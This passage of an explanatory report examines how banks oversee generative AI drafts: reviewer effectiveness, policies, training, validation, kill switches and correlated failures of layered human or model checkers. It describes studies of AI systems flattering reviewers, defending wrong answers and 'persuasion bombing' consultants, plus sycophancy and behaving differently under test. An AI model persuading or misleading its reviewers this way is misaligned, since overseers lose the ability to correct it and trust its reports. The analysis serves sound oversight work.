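The bank could instead give a fifth of the replies a full three-minute review and send the rest unread. If it chose that fifth at random, the reviewers would catch 120 of the 1,000 false statements, compared with the 400 they catch by skimming everything. This approach would catch more than skimming only if the bank could identify a fifth of the replies that contained more than two thirds of the false statements. That might be possible if most errors occur in replies about loan terms and few in replies about branch opening hours.

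### Is human oversight fictional?

Kasneci and Kasneci use the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a person formally supervises an AI system but can't in practice exercise independent judgment. The reviewer may lack the time, expertise, evidence, authority or incentives. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, quote a harsher view from Green, a critic of government algorithms, who argues that people can't perform the oversight that policies demand of them, and that those policies make faulty algorithms look legitimate without fixing them.

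The criticism is clearly right about some arrangements. Reviewers at the hypothetical bank had 36 seconds per reply, so they could not compare most drafts with the underlying contracts, however conscientious they were.

Green's claim is too strong to hold in general. Reviewers removed most of the serious errors from speech recognition notes, and doctors in New York rejected most of the drafts they were offered. Even the radiologists who saw wrong suggestions sometimes overruled them. Rating a control at 90% when it catches 30% of errors badly overstates its effect, but that control would still prevent $30,000 of losses a month at the hypothetical bank.

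In another respect, the charge understates the problem. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial had medical degrees, training in AI, access to other references and an average of more than 12 minutes per case, and wrong advice still lowered their scores. A bank could give its reviewers everything on Kasneci and Kasneci's list and still have a weak control. The list identifies reviews that can't work, but the bank needs to measure results to find out whether its own review works.

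An approval log won't provide that measurement. If the invented bank's reviewers caught every false statement and made no other changes, they would approve 98% of drafts unaltered. If they caught 60%, they would approve 98.8%, and if they read nothing, 100%. Kasneci and Kasneci observe that a high approval rate can mean either that the model is good or that the review is ceremonial. They recommend tracking how long reviewers spend on each case, how often they override the system and what share of planted errors they detect.

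Only about one in five banks used tools to formally monitor how well human review of generative AI works, according to a Risk Benchmarking survey reported in WatersTechnology's *Few banks formally evaluate GenAI human-in-the-loop controls*. These included four of the six global systemically important banks that answered, and two challenger banks. Banks that use these tools track measures such as error detection and how often reviewers escalate a case. If those six were the only banks using them, the survey covered only about 30 banks, so the proportion is approximate.

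Other banks rely on judgment. In the experiment by Biro and colleagues, three quarters of the physicians judged the AI drafts safe, and most of them had missed each error.

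## When the system persuades its reviewer

A reviewer who doubts what a draft says about a fee can ask the assistant that wrote it, "Are you sure?" That takes a few seconds, while finding the clause in the customer's contract might take two minutes. If the draft is wrong, the assistant may correct the mistake, or it may repeat it in a longer and more convincing form.

### Agreement, defense and manipulation

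Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with what the user already believes, even when the user is wrong. Ferrazzi and Smith, in *AI doesn't just make mistakes. It defends them*, cite a finding by the AI company Anthropic that leading assistants can favor answers that match a user's views over more truthful ones. Developers train models on people's ratings of answers, and those ratings can reward sycophancy. A model can therefore become sycophantic without having any aim of its own.

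A model can also defend a wrong answer when a user challenges it. This doesn't require an aim either, because the model's earlier answer is part of the text it continues from, and an argument for that answer is one plausible continuation.

Whether manipulation requires an aim depends on the definition. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. On this view, an assessor could identify manipulation largely by checking what the model told the user. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) groups both under a broader category, which it describes as shifting people's beliefs or feelings to get them to do what you want. This definition implies an aim, which an assessor can rarely establish from a transcript alone.

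A false statement costs the bank the same whether or not the model has an aim, but test results are less reliable if the model has one and behaves differently when it detects a test.

A sycophantic assistant may agree when a reviewer wrongly challenges a correct draft, while an assistant that defends a false draft may lead the reviewer to drop a valid challenge. In an experiment by UNESCO and University College London, researchers asked 15 models factual questions about climate and then repeatedly disagreed with the answers. Every model eventually adopted some of the errors, though Bot Mutiny's *Chatbots can change correct climate answers when challenged* (2026) cautions that this doesn't mean every model changed every answer.

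### The consultants who challenged GPT-4

Randazzo and colleagues studied how a model responds when professionals try to check its work. Walsh, in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, reports that they followed 72 Boston Consulting Group employees who used OpenAI's GPT-4 to decide which of a fictional company's clothing brands to invest in. The employees checked facts, pointed out inconsistencies and proposed alternatives. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in the model's replies. They identified 14, according to State of AI, a consultant's website.

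GPT-4 mostly kept its original recommendation and argued for it more intensely, a pattern the researchers call "persuasion bombing". It first added statistics and other supporting information. If a consultant persisted, it apologized, flattered the consultant and assured them about its effort. After further questions, it used a wider mix of appeals to credibility, logic and rapport. Some replies told the consultant "You are correct in your assessment", so a reply could sound like a concession even though the recommendation stayed the same.

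Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, reports 244 consultants instead of 72. 244 is also the number who used GPT-4 on a very similar task in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a randomized experiment with 758 BCG consultants. The 72 were probably those in that group who tried to validate the model's output. The experiment's designers deliberately chose a task that GPT-4 handled badly.

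| Group | Correct recommendations | Average coherence score |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84% | 5.86 |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 6.90 |
| GPT-4 and a short guide to prompting | 60% | 7.33 |

The consultants who used GPT-4 were wrong more often, but their work scored higher for coherence. A manager who judged the work by how well it read would have trusted the less accurate groups more.

These results don't show that the model's arguments caused the errors. Some consultants handed over nearly the whole task and may never have questioned the first answer. The researchers didn't compare GPT-4 with a version that didn't argue back, so the study can't show how many people changed their minds because of the rhetoric. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?*, which summarizes the researchers' own article, says only that the tactics "could" overwhelm users and lead them to override their judgment.

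The classification of tactics also doesn't separate a misleading defense from a good explanation, because a model that defends a correct answer with relevant figures is appealing to logic too. Skills4Good AI, a company that sells courses on checking AI output, reports 132 validation attempts. That would be fewer than two on average for each of the 72 consultants, so the later stages of the escalation may rest on only a few conversations.

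Downes, a writer on education technology, objects that the study used a model from 2023 and that the task may have had no correct answer. The second objection is weak if the task was the one in the larger experiment, because 84% of the consultants without AI reached the answer scored as correct. The first objection is more serious. The 15 models in the climate experiment gave way under pressure, so a bank can't assume that its own model will behave like GPT-4. The consultant study is good evidence that a model can respond to checking by trying to persuade the reviewer, but it doesn't show how often a current model will.

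### How far conversations change people's minds

Much larger experiments have measured changes in belief, mostly on political questions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 participants, 19 models and 707 political issues. Further training raised the models' persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and changing their instructions raised it by up to 27%. These increases are relative, so if a conversation had moved someone's opinion by 10 points on a 100-point scale, a 51% increase would move it by about 15.

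The researchers also checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims. Where these methods made a model more persuasive, they systematically made its claims less accurate. The methods worked by getting models to use additional information, some of which was false. A reviewer who takes a detailed answer as a sign of careful work could therefore be misled.

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with professional canvassers and world championship debaters in 18,978 conversations. AI was more persuasive even when the experts chose their issues, researched them beforehand and could win £1,000 bonuses. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts the advantage at about 5 points. AI was also nearly three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to a charity.

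The AI's persuasive advantage seems to come mainly from supplying a lot of information quickly. After coaching, the experts were as persuasive as an AI limited to human writing speed and message length. GPT-4's first response to the consultants also added more information. A bank could limit the assistant's explanations to one sentence and a clause number, though nobody has shown that this helps reviewers catch errors.

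In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. The models could substantially raise or lower belief in the theory, and the study found no consistent advantage for the accurate side. Participants rated the models that promoted the theory as more informative than those that argued against it.

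Telling the models to give only accurate information greatly reduced their ability to promote conspiracies. The same instruction may help a bank less, because the researchers had allowed the models to lie until the instruction withdrew that permission, and a bank's assistant that invents a fee usually never had it. Telling the assistant to be accurate also won't give it the correct fee if it hasn't read the contract.

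### From political opinions to loan contracts

Reviewers should be harder to persuade than the participants in these experiments. The bank has not told its assistant to change anyone's mind, and a reviewer can settle a question about a fee by reading the contract, whereas no document can settle a political disagreement. But a reviewer who relies on the conversation without opening the contract has little more to go on than someone discussing an unfamiliar policy.

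Tadepalli and Linch both doubt that AI's success at persuasion in experiments has carried over to the wider world, and Tadepalli finds no evidence of large effects outside studies. This is a good reason to be cautious about predictions of mass political persuasion, but it is less reassuring about reviewers, who can't ignore an AI as easily as voters can. A reviewer who has just asked the assistant a question will probably read the answer.

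Knowing that the other party is a machine may not protect reviewers either. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people debated matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued less and changed their minds more. People in pilot studies had described an AI's position as fixed, so the debaters may have seen little point in arguing. The topics were trivial and the right answers unclear, but a bank reviewer with a long queue has another reason not to argue.

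### Asking the assistant to justify itself

Asking a colleague to justify a doubtful statement is a sound check. She can say which document she read, may admit that she was guessing, and risks her reputation if she bluffs, so her answer gives the reviewer information that the draft lacked.

An assistant's justification is more text from the system that the reviewer is testing. It may cite the right clause or invent one, and it may not describe how the model arrived at the fee. If a prompt injection in the customer's letter shaped the draft, it could shape the justification too. The reviewer now has two texts to check, and the second may make the first look more reliable, even to a reviewer who has resisted automation bias and noticed the problem.

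Questioning the assistant is useful only if it responds differently when it is wrong. Suppose the invented bank's reviewers become suspicious of 120 of the 200 false statements and of 240 correct drafts, and ask the assistant about all 360. Assume it stands by 70% of the false statements and 90% of the correct drafts.

| Assistant's response | False statements | Correct drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Stands by the draft | 84 | 216 |
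| Backs down | 36 | 24 |

A third of the suspicious drafts are wrong. Among those the assistant defends when questioned, 28% are wrong, so the reviewers learn very little from its assurance. If they accept it anyway, they catch only 36 false statements, and the review is 18% effective. The other 164 reach customers and cost $82,000. The reviewers might also add new errors by changing the 24 accurate drafts on which the assistant backed down.

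If the reviewers opened the contract in all 360 cases and read it correctly, they would catch all 120 false statements they suspected, and the review would be 60% effective. At two minutes each, this would take 12 of their 500 hours a month. The response rates are invented, but a bank can measure the rates for its own assistant by challenging it on statements the bank already knows to be true or false.

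### Checks that don't rely on the assistant's argument

The consultant study recommends checking facts outside the chat, according to Walsh, but did not test this. The larger BCG experiment offers indirect support, since consultants who worked from the company's data and interview notes without AI were the most accurate. But they were solving the problem from scratch, and a consultant who checks the same notes after reading a persuasive answer may interpret them differently.

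Walsh's *3 ways to use AI* describes further evidence from the 244 consultants who had GPT-4. About 14% kept control of the analysis and asked the model only narrow questions, such as the formula for a growth rate. Their recommendations were more accurate than those of consultants who debated with the model throughout or handed it the task. But the consultants chose how to work, and the most capable may have preferred narrow questions.

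The evidence for withholding the model's explanation is more direct. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* describes an experiment in which 228 experienced evaluators judged nearly 50 entries to an innovation competition. Some worked without AI, some saw a model's recommendation to pass or reject each entry, and some saw the recommendation with written reasons. The reasons made the advice more persuasive but did not make the evaluators' decisions more accurate.

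Judging an innovation is more subjective than checking a fee, and the researchers could measure accuracy only against the opinions of four experts. The hypothetical bank also can't hide the draft, because the reviewer has to approve it. But it could switch off the chat during review. It could also have reviewers note the fee from the contract before they see the draft, which would keep a confident sentence in the draft from influencing how they read the clause.

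Checking a draft with another model, as the consultant study also suggests, avoids asking a system to judge an answer it has already defended. But the second model may share the first one's errors.

A bank can also fix its acceptance criteria in advance, for example by requiring every fee in a reply to match the customer's record, whatever the assistant says. The evidence for this is mostly by analogy. At Citigroup, a trader clicked through hundreds of warnings but could not override the hard blocks. A criterion that a reviewer can waive after a convincing explanation is closer to a warning than a hard block, so the bank would need software to hold any reply whose fees don't match.

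Fixed criteria work only for statements that the bank can compare with a record. If the assistant proposes waiving a charge because a customer was recently bereaved, the reviewer can check the size of the charge against the contract but has to judge whether the bank should waive it. The reviewer could make that judgment from the customer's letter and the bank's policy before reading the assistant's reasons.

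## Policies, training, validation and records

Some controls check the AI's draft directly, such as a rule that holds back any reply with the wrong fee. Banks also count measures that act before or after the draft as controls. Policies and training are meant to change how employees use AI, validation tests the system before launch, and logs record what it did. There is little evidence that policies or training help people catch AI errors. Validation can keep a bad system from launching, but its results go out of date when the system changes. A log reduces losses only if someone reads it and acts in time.

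### Policies and unapproved tools

An AI policy tells employees which tools they may use, for which tasks and with what checks. If employees follow it, the policy can keep customer data out of public chatbots and the approved assistant away from untested tasks, but it does not change how often that assistant gets facts wrong.

Many employees don't follow their company's AI policy. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, Use and Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. A University of Melbourne team led the design, data collection and analysis, with the accounting and consulting firm KPMG as a partner. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on finding unapproved AI agents on company computers, reports the main workplace results. Of the employees surveyed, 58% regularly used AI for work, and free public tools (70%) were more common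 than employer-provided tools (42%). In addition, 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke company policy, and 61% had avoided revealing that they used it.

These figures don't measure the use of unapproved tools exactly, since an employer may allow a free chatbot and an employee can misuse an approved one. They are also nearly two years old. Gallup (2026) surveyed 23,717 US employees in February, which provides newer but less direct evidence. Half of them used AI at work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work* (2026), but only 41% said their organization had adopted it. So at least 9% used AI without reporting that their employer had adopted it. Some of them may have found their own tools, and others may not have known about an official one. HR Dive reported that Gallup allowed for both explanations when it found a similar gap in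 an earlier survey.

Unapproved use affects a risk rating because it bypasses the controls the bank counted when it set the rating. Suppose the invented bank's employees write another 2,000 replies a month themselves and secretly use a public chatbot for 500 of them. The chatbot can't read customers' contracts, so assume 4% of its replies contain a material false statement. Those 20 false statements would cost $10,000 a month, as much as the whole residual risk the bank estimated for its official assistant. None of them would pass through the review queue or appear in the assistant's logs.

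Banning AI may only hide its use. Samsung had good reason to ban generative AI tools in 2023, after employees uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot. But *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), an interview study of blind and low-vision software professionals, included eight people whose employers prohibited generative AI, and some admitted using it secretly. One participant, who sometimes supervised colleagues, had "turned a blind eye" to such use. The sample was small, and these employees had unusually strong reasons to want the tools. A bank can block public chatbots on its own computers, but not on an employee's phone.

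Policies that require employees to check AI output are hard to enforce too. Most employees in the Melbourne survey admitted using AI results at work without fact-checking them, according to Desmarais (2025).

### A law firm with rules, training and a second review

On April 9, 2026, the New York law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in bankruptcy court for the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings. Nine days later, Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) admitted in a letter to the judge that the motion contained AI hallucinations. Another law firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, had alerted it to the errors.

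Sullivan & Cromwell had controls aimed at this mistake. Its lawyers had to complete two training modules before they could use generative AI, and the firm tracked who had done so. The training warned of invented citations and told lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything". The office manual required them to independently check every citation and answer from an AI program. The firm also had a general process for reviewing citations, whatever their source. According to the letter, the firm's AI policies "were not followed", and the citation review missed the errors.

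The firm required lawyers to take training before they could use the tools, and this was the one rule it could easily enforce. But the rule ensured only that lawyers had taken the course, and the firm still relied on each of them to do the checking.

The letter corrects about 40 errors, including wrong page and volume numbers and quotations that don't appear in the cited cases, according to Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us’* (2026). About half are in other filings in the case, and the firm doesn't believe AI caused those. Even in the motion, some errors appear to be at least partly manual, and the citation review missed them as well. The review was therefore weak against human errors too, and the firm could have discovered this before it adopted AI by rechecking a sample of old filings.

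One case can't show how often such controls fail. The account also comes from the firm, which had an interest in telling the judge that its rules were rigorous, so its admission that the review failed is more credible. The firm said it was considering improvements to its training and review. More training seems less promising than better review, since the existing course already covered this mistake.

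### Does training help people catch errors?

Training can teach people how AI works and where it tends to fail. The trial of AI-trained physicians can't show whether training also helps people catch more false statements, because it had no untrained group.

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) compared trained and untrained people. The trained group learned about language models by role-playing the training of one. Afterward, they scored higher than the control group on an AI literacy scale (55.2 against 51.4). The table gives some of the individual results. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the training had no effect, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

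| Item | Trained | Untrained | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data literacy | 5.51 | 4.41 | below 0.001 |
| Understanding AI concepts | 5.45 | 4.82 | below 0.001 |
| Detecting AI | 5.16 | 4.89 | 0.066 |
| Recognizing AI persuasion | 5.53 | 5.42 | 0.381 |

The training clearly improved scores for knowledge of how models work, but not for the two skills closest to a reviewer's job. Even those two skills are only loosely related to checking a bank's letters, because someone can recognize that a machine wrote a letter and still miss the wrong fee in it.

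Training people to recognize fake images has produced better results. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) found that brief instruction from experts made professional analysts more accurate at telling real images from AI-generated ones. The experts taught them to look for artifacts, the visible flaws that image generators leave. A false statement about a fee has no such flaws, so this method probably wouldn't help a bank's reviewers catch one. The bank would have to train them to check the statement against the contract.

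The same paper notes that training often makes people more suspicious of real images, though the analysts avoided this. At the invented bank, extra suspicion could cancel the benefit of training. Suppose training raises the share of false statements that reviewers catch from 60% to 70%, so they catch 20 more each month. If it also leads them to introduce errors into another 0.2% of the 9,800 correct drafts, they add about 20 false statements.

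More specific instruction might work better. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) proposes giving users simple summaries of how a model is likely to perform, though it doesn't measure the effect. The invented bank could tell reviewers that most false statements concern early repayment fees, which is more useful than a general warning that AI makes mistakes. The bank could instead change the assistant. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites experiments in which users became better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones when the model's expressed confidence matched its accuracy.

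A bank that wants to count training toward a lower risk rating can easily test whether the training works. It could train half of its reviewers, put the same known errors in every reviewer's queue, and compare how many errors each group catches and how many correct drafts each group makes wrong.

### Why a test before launch goes out of date

Validation tests whether a system is fit for its purpose. Of the four controls, only validation can keep a bad system from reaching customers. It also supplies the baseline error rate needed to tell whether the system has become worse. But a test before launch measures one model, with one set of instructions, on one mix of requests, so the result remains a good guide only while all three stay much the same.

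Suppose the invented bank finds a 2% error rate in January and schedules its next test for the following January. At the start of April the vendor updates the model, and the rate rises to 3%, or 300 false statements a month. If reviewers catch 60% of them, an extra 40 reach customers each month. By the next test, nine months later, the update has cost the bank $180,000.

Changes inside the bank can have the same effect. If a manager tells the assistant to keep replies short, it might leave out the sentence explaining that early repayment is free only after two years. A new use can make the old test irrelevant even if the software stays the same. If the collections department starts using the assistant to write to customers who have missed payments, a test on ordinary inquiries gives little idea of how accurate those letters will be.

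*A global governance framework for generative artificial intelligence in financial risk management* objects to periodic review because of this practical problem. It proposes continuous supervision of the system and records of its prompts that auditors can examine. In a pilot on 100 excerpts from public financial risk documents, its package of governance measures cut the hallucination rate by about 78%, from 14.2% to 3.1%. But the pilot used a fixed version of GPT-4, an old model, so it shows that governance can reduce errors in a stable system, but not whether continuous supervision would catch an update that made a system worse.

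Many financial firms depend on models that other companies control. About 100 firms described their own practices in *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a Bank of England survey conducted with the FCA. *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important. Only 24% of firms said they understood these systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on suppliers' assurances. A firm that relies on these assurances may learn of an update only if the supplier mentions it.

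Testing the model alone can also mislead, even when nothing changes. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes a randomized study in which 1,298 people worked through medical scenarios. The language models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases when researchers tested them alone, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The invented bank's test should therefore include its reviewers and measure the letters customers would receive.

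More frequent testing won't reliably detect small changes if the samples are small. If the bank checks 100 drafts a week and the true error rate is still 2%, it will find three or more false statements in about a third of weeks. It should also expect to find three if the rate has risen to 3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, the bank would need to check roughly 1,700 drafts, which would take about 57 hours at two minutes each.

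A fixed set of questions with known answers takes less work, because software can run and mark it after every update or change to the instructions. It won't reveal problems with a new use, since the questions reflect the old uses. The bank therefore needs a policy requiring a new test for any new use, and employees have to follow it.

### Logs, alarms and the ability to stop

A bank can use a log to find a pattern of errors, trace its cause and identify the affected customers. How much this limits the loss depends on how quickly someone notices and stops the problem.

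Suppose a change to the source documents makes the invented bank's assistant quote an outdated fee in all 50 of its daily replies about early repayment. Reviewers catch 60% of these replies, so 20 reach customers each day, at a cost of $10,000.

| When someone stops the fault | False statements sent | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 working day | 20 | $10,000 |
| After 5 working days | 100 | $50,000 |
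| After 20 working days | 400 | $200,000 |
| After 60 working days | 1,200 | $600,000 |

The log is equally complete in every row. The losses differ because of the monitoring and the response.

A kill switch shuts a system down quickly. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, argues that a bank must decide before an incident who may use it, because a model can repeat one fault across thousands of decisions before anyone notices. Managers may still hesitate to use the switch if the bank has no plan for doing the work without the model. For example, writing 500 replies a day by hand, at ten minutes each, would take about 83 hours, or more than ten employees.

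A kill switch also does not help with a slow decline that nobody has noticed. In *The Kill Switch Is the Smoke Alarm, Not the Fire Code*, Meghji considers this the worse danger. A drifting model could make thousands of slightly wrong decisions a day for months, which Meghji calls a failure of monitoring.

For its *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026), Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software and services to banks, had 230 US banking professionals choose the area of AI incident response in which their institution was "least prepared". Regulatory reporting of AI failures was the choice of 37.83%, and kill-switch protocols of 34.35%. The other two options were compensating customers and preparing for attacks. The first two shares add up to about 72%, the best-known figure on banks' readiness, which appears in the title of Crosman's June 2026 article on the survey, *72% of banks lack AI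 model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* (Crosman, 2026). However, the survey did not find that 72% of banks lacked these controls.

Respondents had to choose one of the four areas even if their bank was well prepared in all of them. If everyone had chosen at random, about half would have named reporting or kill switches. The 72% is therefore evidence that these two areas are relatively weak, but it doesn't show how many banks lack either. The company's own press release added to the confusion by describing the 34.35% as people who said kill-switch protocols "aren't in place".

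Other surveys do suggest a shortage of working controls. *Op Risk Benchmarking* (2026), a study of 61 banks by the trade publication Risk.net, found that most had too few controls to contain AI risk and that responsibility for the risk was fragmented. The accounting and consulting firm Grant Thornton (2026) surveyed 950 executives and found that banks were more likely than any other industry surveyed to say their AI controls were untested. An untested kill switch might stop the assistant from producing new drafts but leave hundreds of faulty ones in the review queue.

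### Controls needed for accountability

A compliance officer could reply that an organization needs policies, training records and logs mainly to establish who was responsible for what, to compensate the people it has harmed and to answer to its supervisor, rather than to reduce errors.

The legal cases support this reply. In November 2026, Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reported on a brief in a Delaware federal court that cited authorities AI had invented. The judge found that three lawyers had violated rules of professional conduct but sanctioned only two of them. The third, a local lawyer, said he had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. The rules did not prevent the false citations, but they gave the judge a basis for deciding whom to hold responsible. Similarly, Sullivan & Cromwell could tell the judge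 in its case which of the firm's rules its lawyers had broken.

Accountability is a good reason to keep a control that catches few errors, but not to lower the risk rating, because the rating describes expected losses and knowing who was at fault doesn't reduce them.

Records can reduce those losses if the bank uses them to correct errors. Suppose the invented bank stops quoting the outdated fee after five days, when 100 customers have received it. It can search the log for that fee and write to all of them. If prompt correction halves the average cost of each false statement, the loss falls from $50,000 to $25,000, and the difference is due to the log and the bank's response. The search works because one fault put the same wrong figure in all 100 letters. Unrelated hallucinations in 10,000 letters would share no phrase to search for, so the bank would have to check the letters against the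 contracts again.

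## Whether several controls count as separate layers

A bank's controls for an AI assistant might include a login, a policy, a human reviewer and a log. Multiplying their miss rates gives the share of errors that get past all four only if each control acts on the error in question and the controls fail independently of one another. Otherwise the estimate can be much too low.

### The arithmetic of a second reviewer

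Suppose two people at the invented bank review every draft, and each, working alone, would miss 40% of false statements. Of the 200 false statements a month, 80 get past the first reviewer. If the second reviewer also misses 40% of those 80, then 32 reach customers, or 16% of the 200. The monthly loss falls from $40,000 to $16,000.

This assumes that the second reviewer is as good at catching the 80 as at catching false statements in general. But a trained reviewer has already accepted all 80, so they probably include most of the plausible errors and few of the obvious ones.

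A bank that knows only that each reviewer misses 40% of the errors can't tell how many both will miss. The number could be anywhere from 0, if each catches everything the other misses, to 80, if they miss exactly the same statements. In the second case, the second review achieves nothing and all 80 reach customers.

### How nuclear engineers allow for dependence

Engineers who assess nuclear plants have long had to estimate how often a worker makes a mistake that a checker then misses. Swain and Guttmann set out a method for this in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980; final edition 1983). The method became known as THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction). They call full independence between a worker and a checker "most unusual" and define five levels of dependence, each with its own formula.

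In the table, N is the second reviewer's ordinary miss rate, which is 0.4 at the invented bank.

| Dependence | Chance of missing what the first reviewer missed | With N = 0.4 | False statements that reach customers | Monthly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 40% | 32 | $16,000 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 43% | 34 | $17,000 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 49% | 39 | $19,500 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 70% | 56 | $28,000 |
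| Complete | 1 | 100% | 80 | $40,000 |

The three middle formulas move the miss rate from N toward certain failure by a twentieth of the way for low dependence, a seventh for moderate and half for high. Swain and Guttmann chose these fractions because they gave believable results for nuclear plants, after rejecting a version that used roughly a quarter, a half and three quarters. Applying the formulas to the review of AI drafts is only an illustration. Swain and Guttmann advise analysts to use real data instead wherever it exists, and to choose the higher level of dependence when in doubt between two.

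The level of dependence can determine the bank's rating. If the "low" band ends at a loss of $25,000 a month, the process falls well inside it with two independent reviewers but outside it with two highly dependent ones. Dependence also affects whether the second review, which takes another 500 hours a month, is worth paying for. It would prevent a further $24,000 of losses if the reviewers were independent, or $48 per hour of work, but only $12,000 if they were highly dependent, or $24 per hour.

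Ignoring dependence between controls understates risk by a larger factor when the controls are good. High dependence between two reviewers lets through 1.75 times as many errors as independence would if each reviewer misses 40%, and about 50 times as many if each misses 1%. A bank that multiplies two excellent control ratings therefore has the most reason to check whether the controls are independent.

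Herberger and Boring (2016) show in *Human Failure Event Dependence* that the formulas can break the laws of probability when the two miss rates differ. If the second reviewer is a specialist who misses only 5% of the 200 false statements, at most 10 can get past both reviewers, yet the formula for high dependence gives 42. That would be possible only if the specialist became less careful after seeing a colleague's approval. Herberger and Boring also object that THERP ignores negative dependence, in which one person's error makes another's less likely. For example, a reviewer who knows that a colleague is weak on loan terms might check those with extra care.

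### What makes two reviewers miss the same error

Two checks often fail together because they rely on the same thing. Swain and Guttmann describe a technician who calibrates three instruments in a row. If the technician had a 1% chance of getting each one wrong and the errors were independent, all three would be wrong one time in a million. But the technician uses the same test equipment for all three, and has a 1% chance of setting it up incorrectly. Swain and Guttmann assume a 90% chance that the technician becomes suspicious at the second instrument, which still leaves a one in a thousand chance that all three calibrations are wrong.

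An AI summary could have the same effect as the faulty test equipment. Suppose both reviewers at the bank read an AI-written summary of the customer's contract instead of the contract. If the summary leaves out the early repayment fee, both will approve a draft that says repayment is free, however carefully they read.

In a similar example from the handbook, a customer gives a tax preparer a believable but incorrect record of expenses, and the preparer cannot detect the error. The customer and preparer are completely dependent for errors in that record. If the customer also works out the tax separately, the arithmetic errors the two make are independent. In the same way, two reviewers who share a faulty summary could still catch each other's oversights in a bank customer's name or address. The bank therefore needs a separate estimate of dependence for each kind of error.

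Trust between colleagues is another cause of dependence. Whaley and Kelly (2012) consider dependence likely when a checker knows and trusts the operator and doesn't have to fill in a form. Their paper, *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, covers a later nuclear method based partly on THERP. A bank recreates this situation if its software shows the second reviewer that a respected colleague has already approved the draft. Hiding the first decision would remove that cue, though the second reviewer would still know that someone else had reviewed the draft.

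Whaley and Kelly trace much dependence to a mistaken understanding of the situation that persists from one action to the next. Replacing the crew or waiting longer may not help, because people in the same organization often share the same beliefs. New information corrects the mistake more reliably. In their example, reactor operators might disbelieve an instrument that shows the coolant level falling. But if the level kept falling, the pumps would start to malfunction and set off alarms. Whaley and Kelly treat the operators' response to those alarms as independent of their earlier mistake.

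A second bank reviewer who opens the contract can correct a colleague's mistaken belief about the fee, but one who reads only the draft has the same evidence as the first. The second reviewer's chance of missing the error also depends on why the first missed it. If the first understood the contract but clicked "approve" by accident, the second is no more likely than usual to miss the error. If the first believed that all the bank's loans allow free early repayment, a colleague who took the same training course may believe it too.

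Whaley and Kelly warn against always assuming dependence. They consider independence more likely between whole events, each made up of many tasks, than between the individual steps that Swain and Guttmann analyzed. But two people checking the same sentence in a letter are closer to two steps in one task than to two separate events.

### When the second checker is another model

A bank could save the 500 hours by using a second language model as the second checker. Gorbett and colleagues give a formula for how often two checkers accept the same false claim:

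joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the checkers' errors. If each miss rate is 40%, the probability that both checkers miss is 0.16 + 0.24ρ. A correlation of 0.5 gives 28%, the same result as high dependence in THERP. When the miss rates are equal, THERP's low and moderate dependence correspond to correlations of 0.05 and about 0.14.

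Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families on true and false claims. In tests that read the models' internal activity instead of their written answers, the average correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families. At the invented bank's miss rates, about 49 false statements would get through with two models from the same family and about 44 with two from different families, compared with 32 if the misses were independent. Using a different family would stop only about five more. In the study's own data, the share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9% when the families differed, but it rose slightly with another way of reading the models.

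If a bank has a second model answer a customer's question separately and flags any disagreement, it will miss errors where both models give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measured how often models share wrong answers, using 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. In a larger comparison of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for guessing. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions they both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

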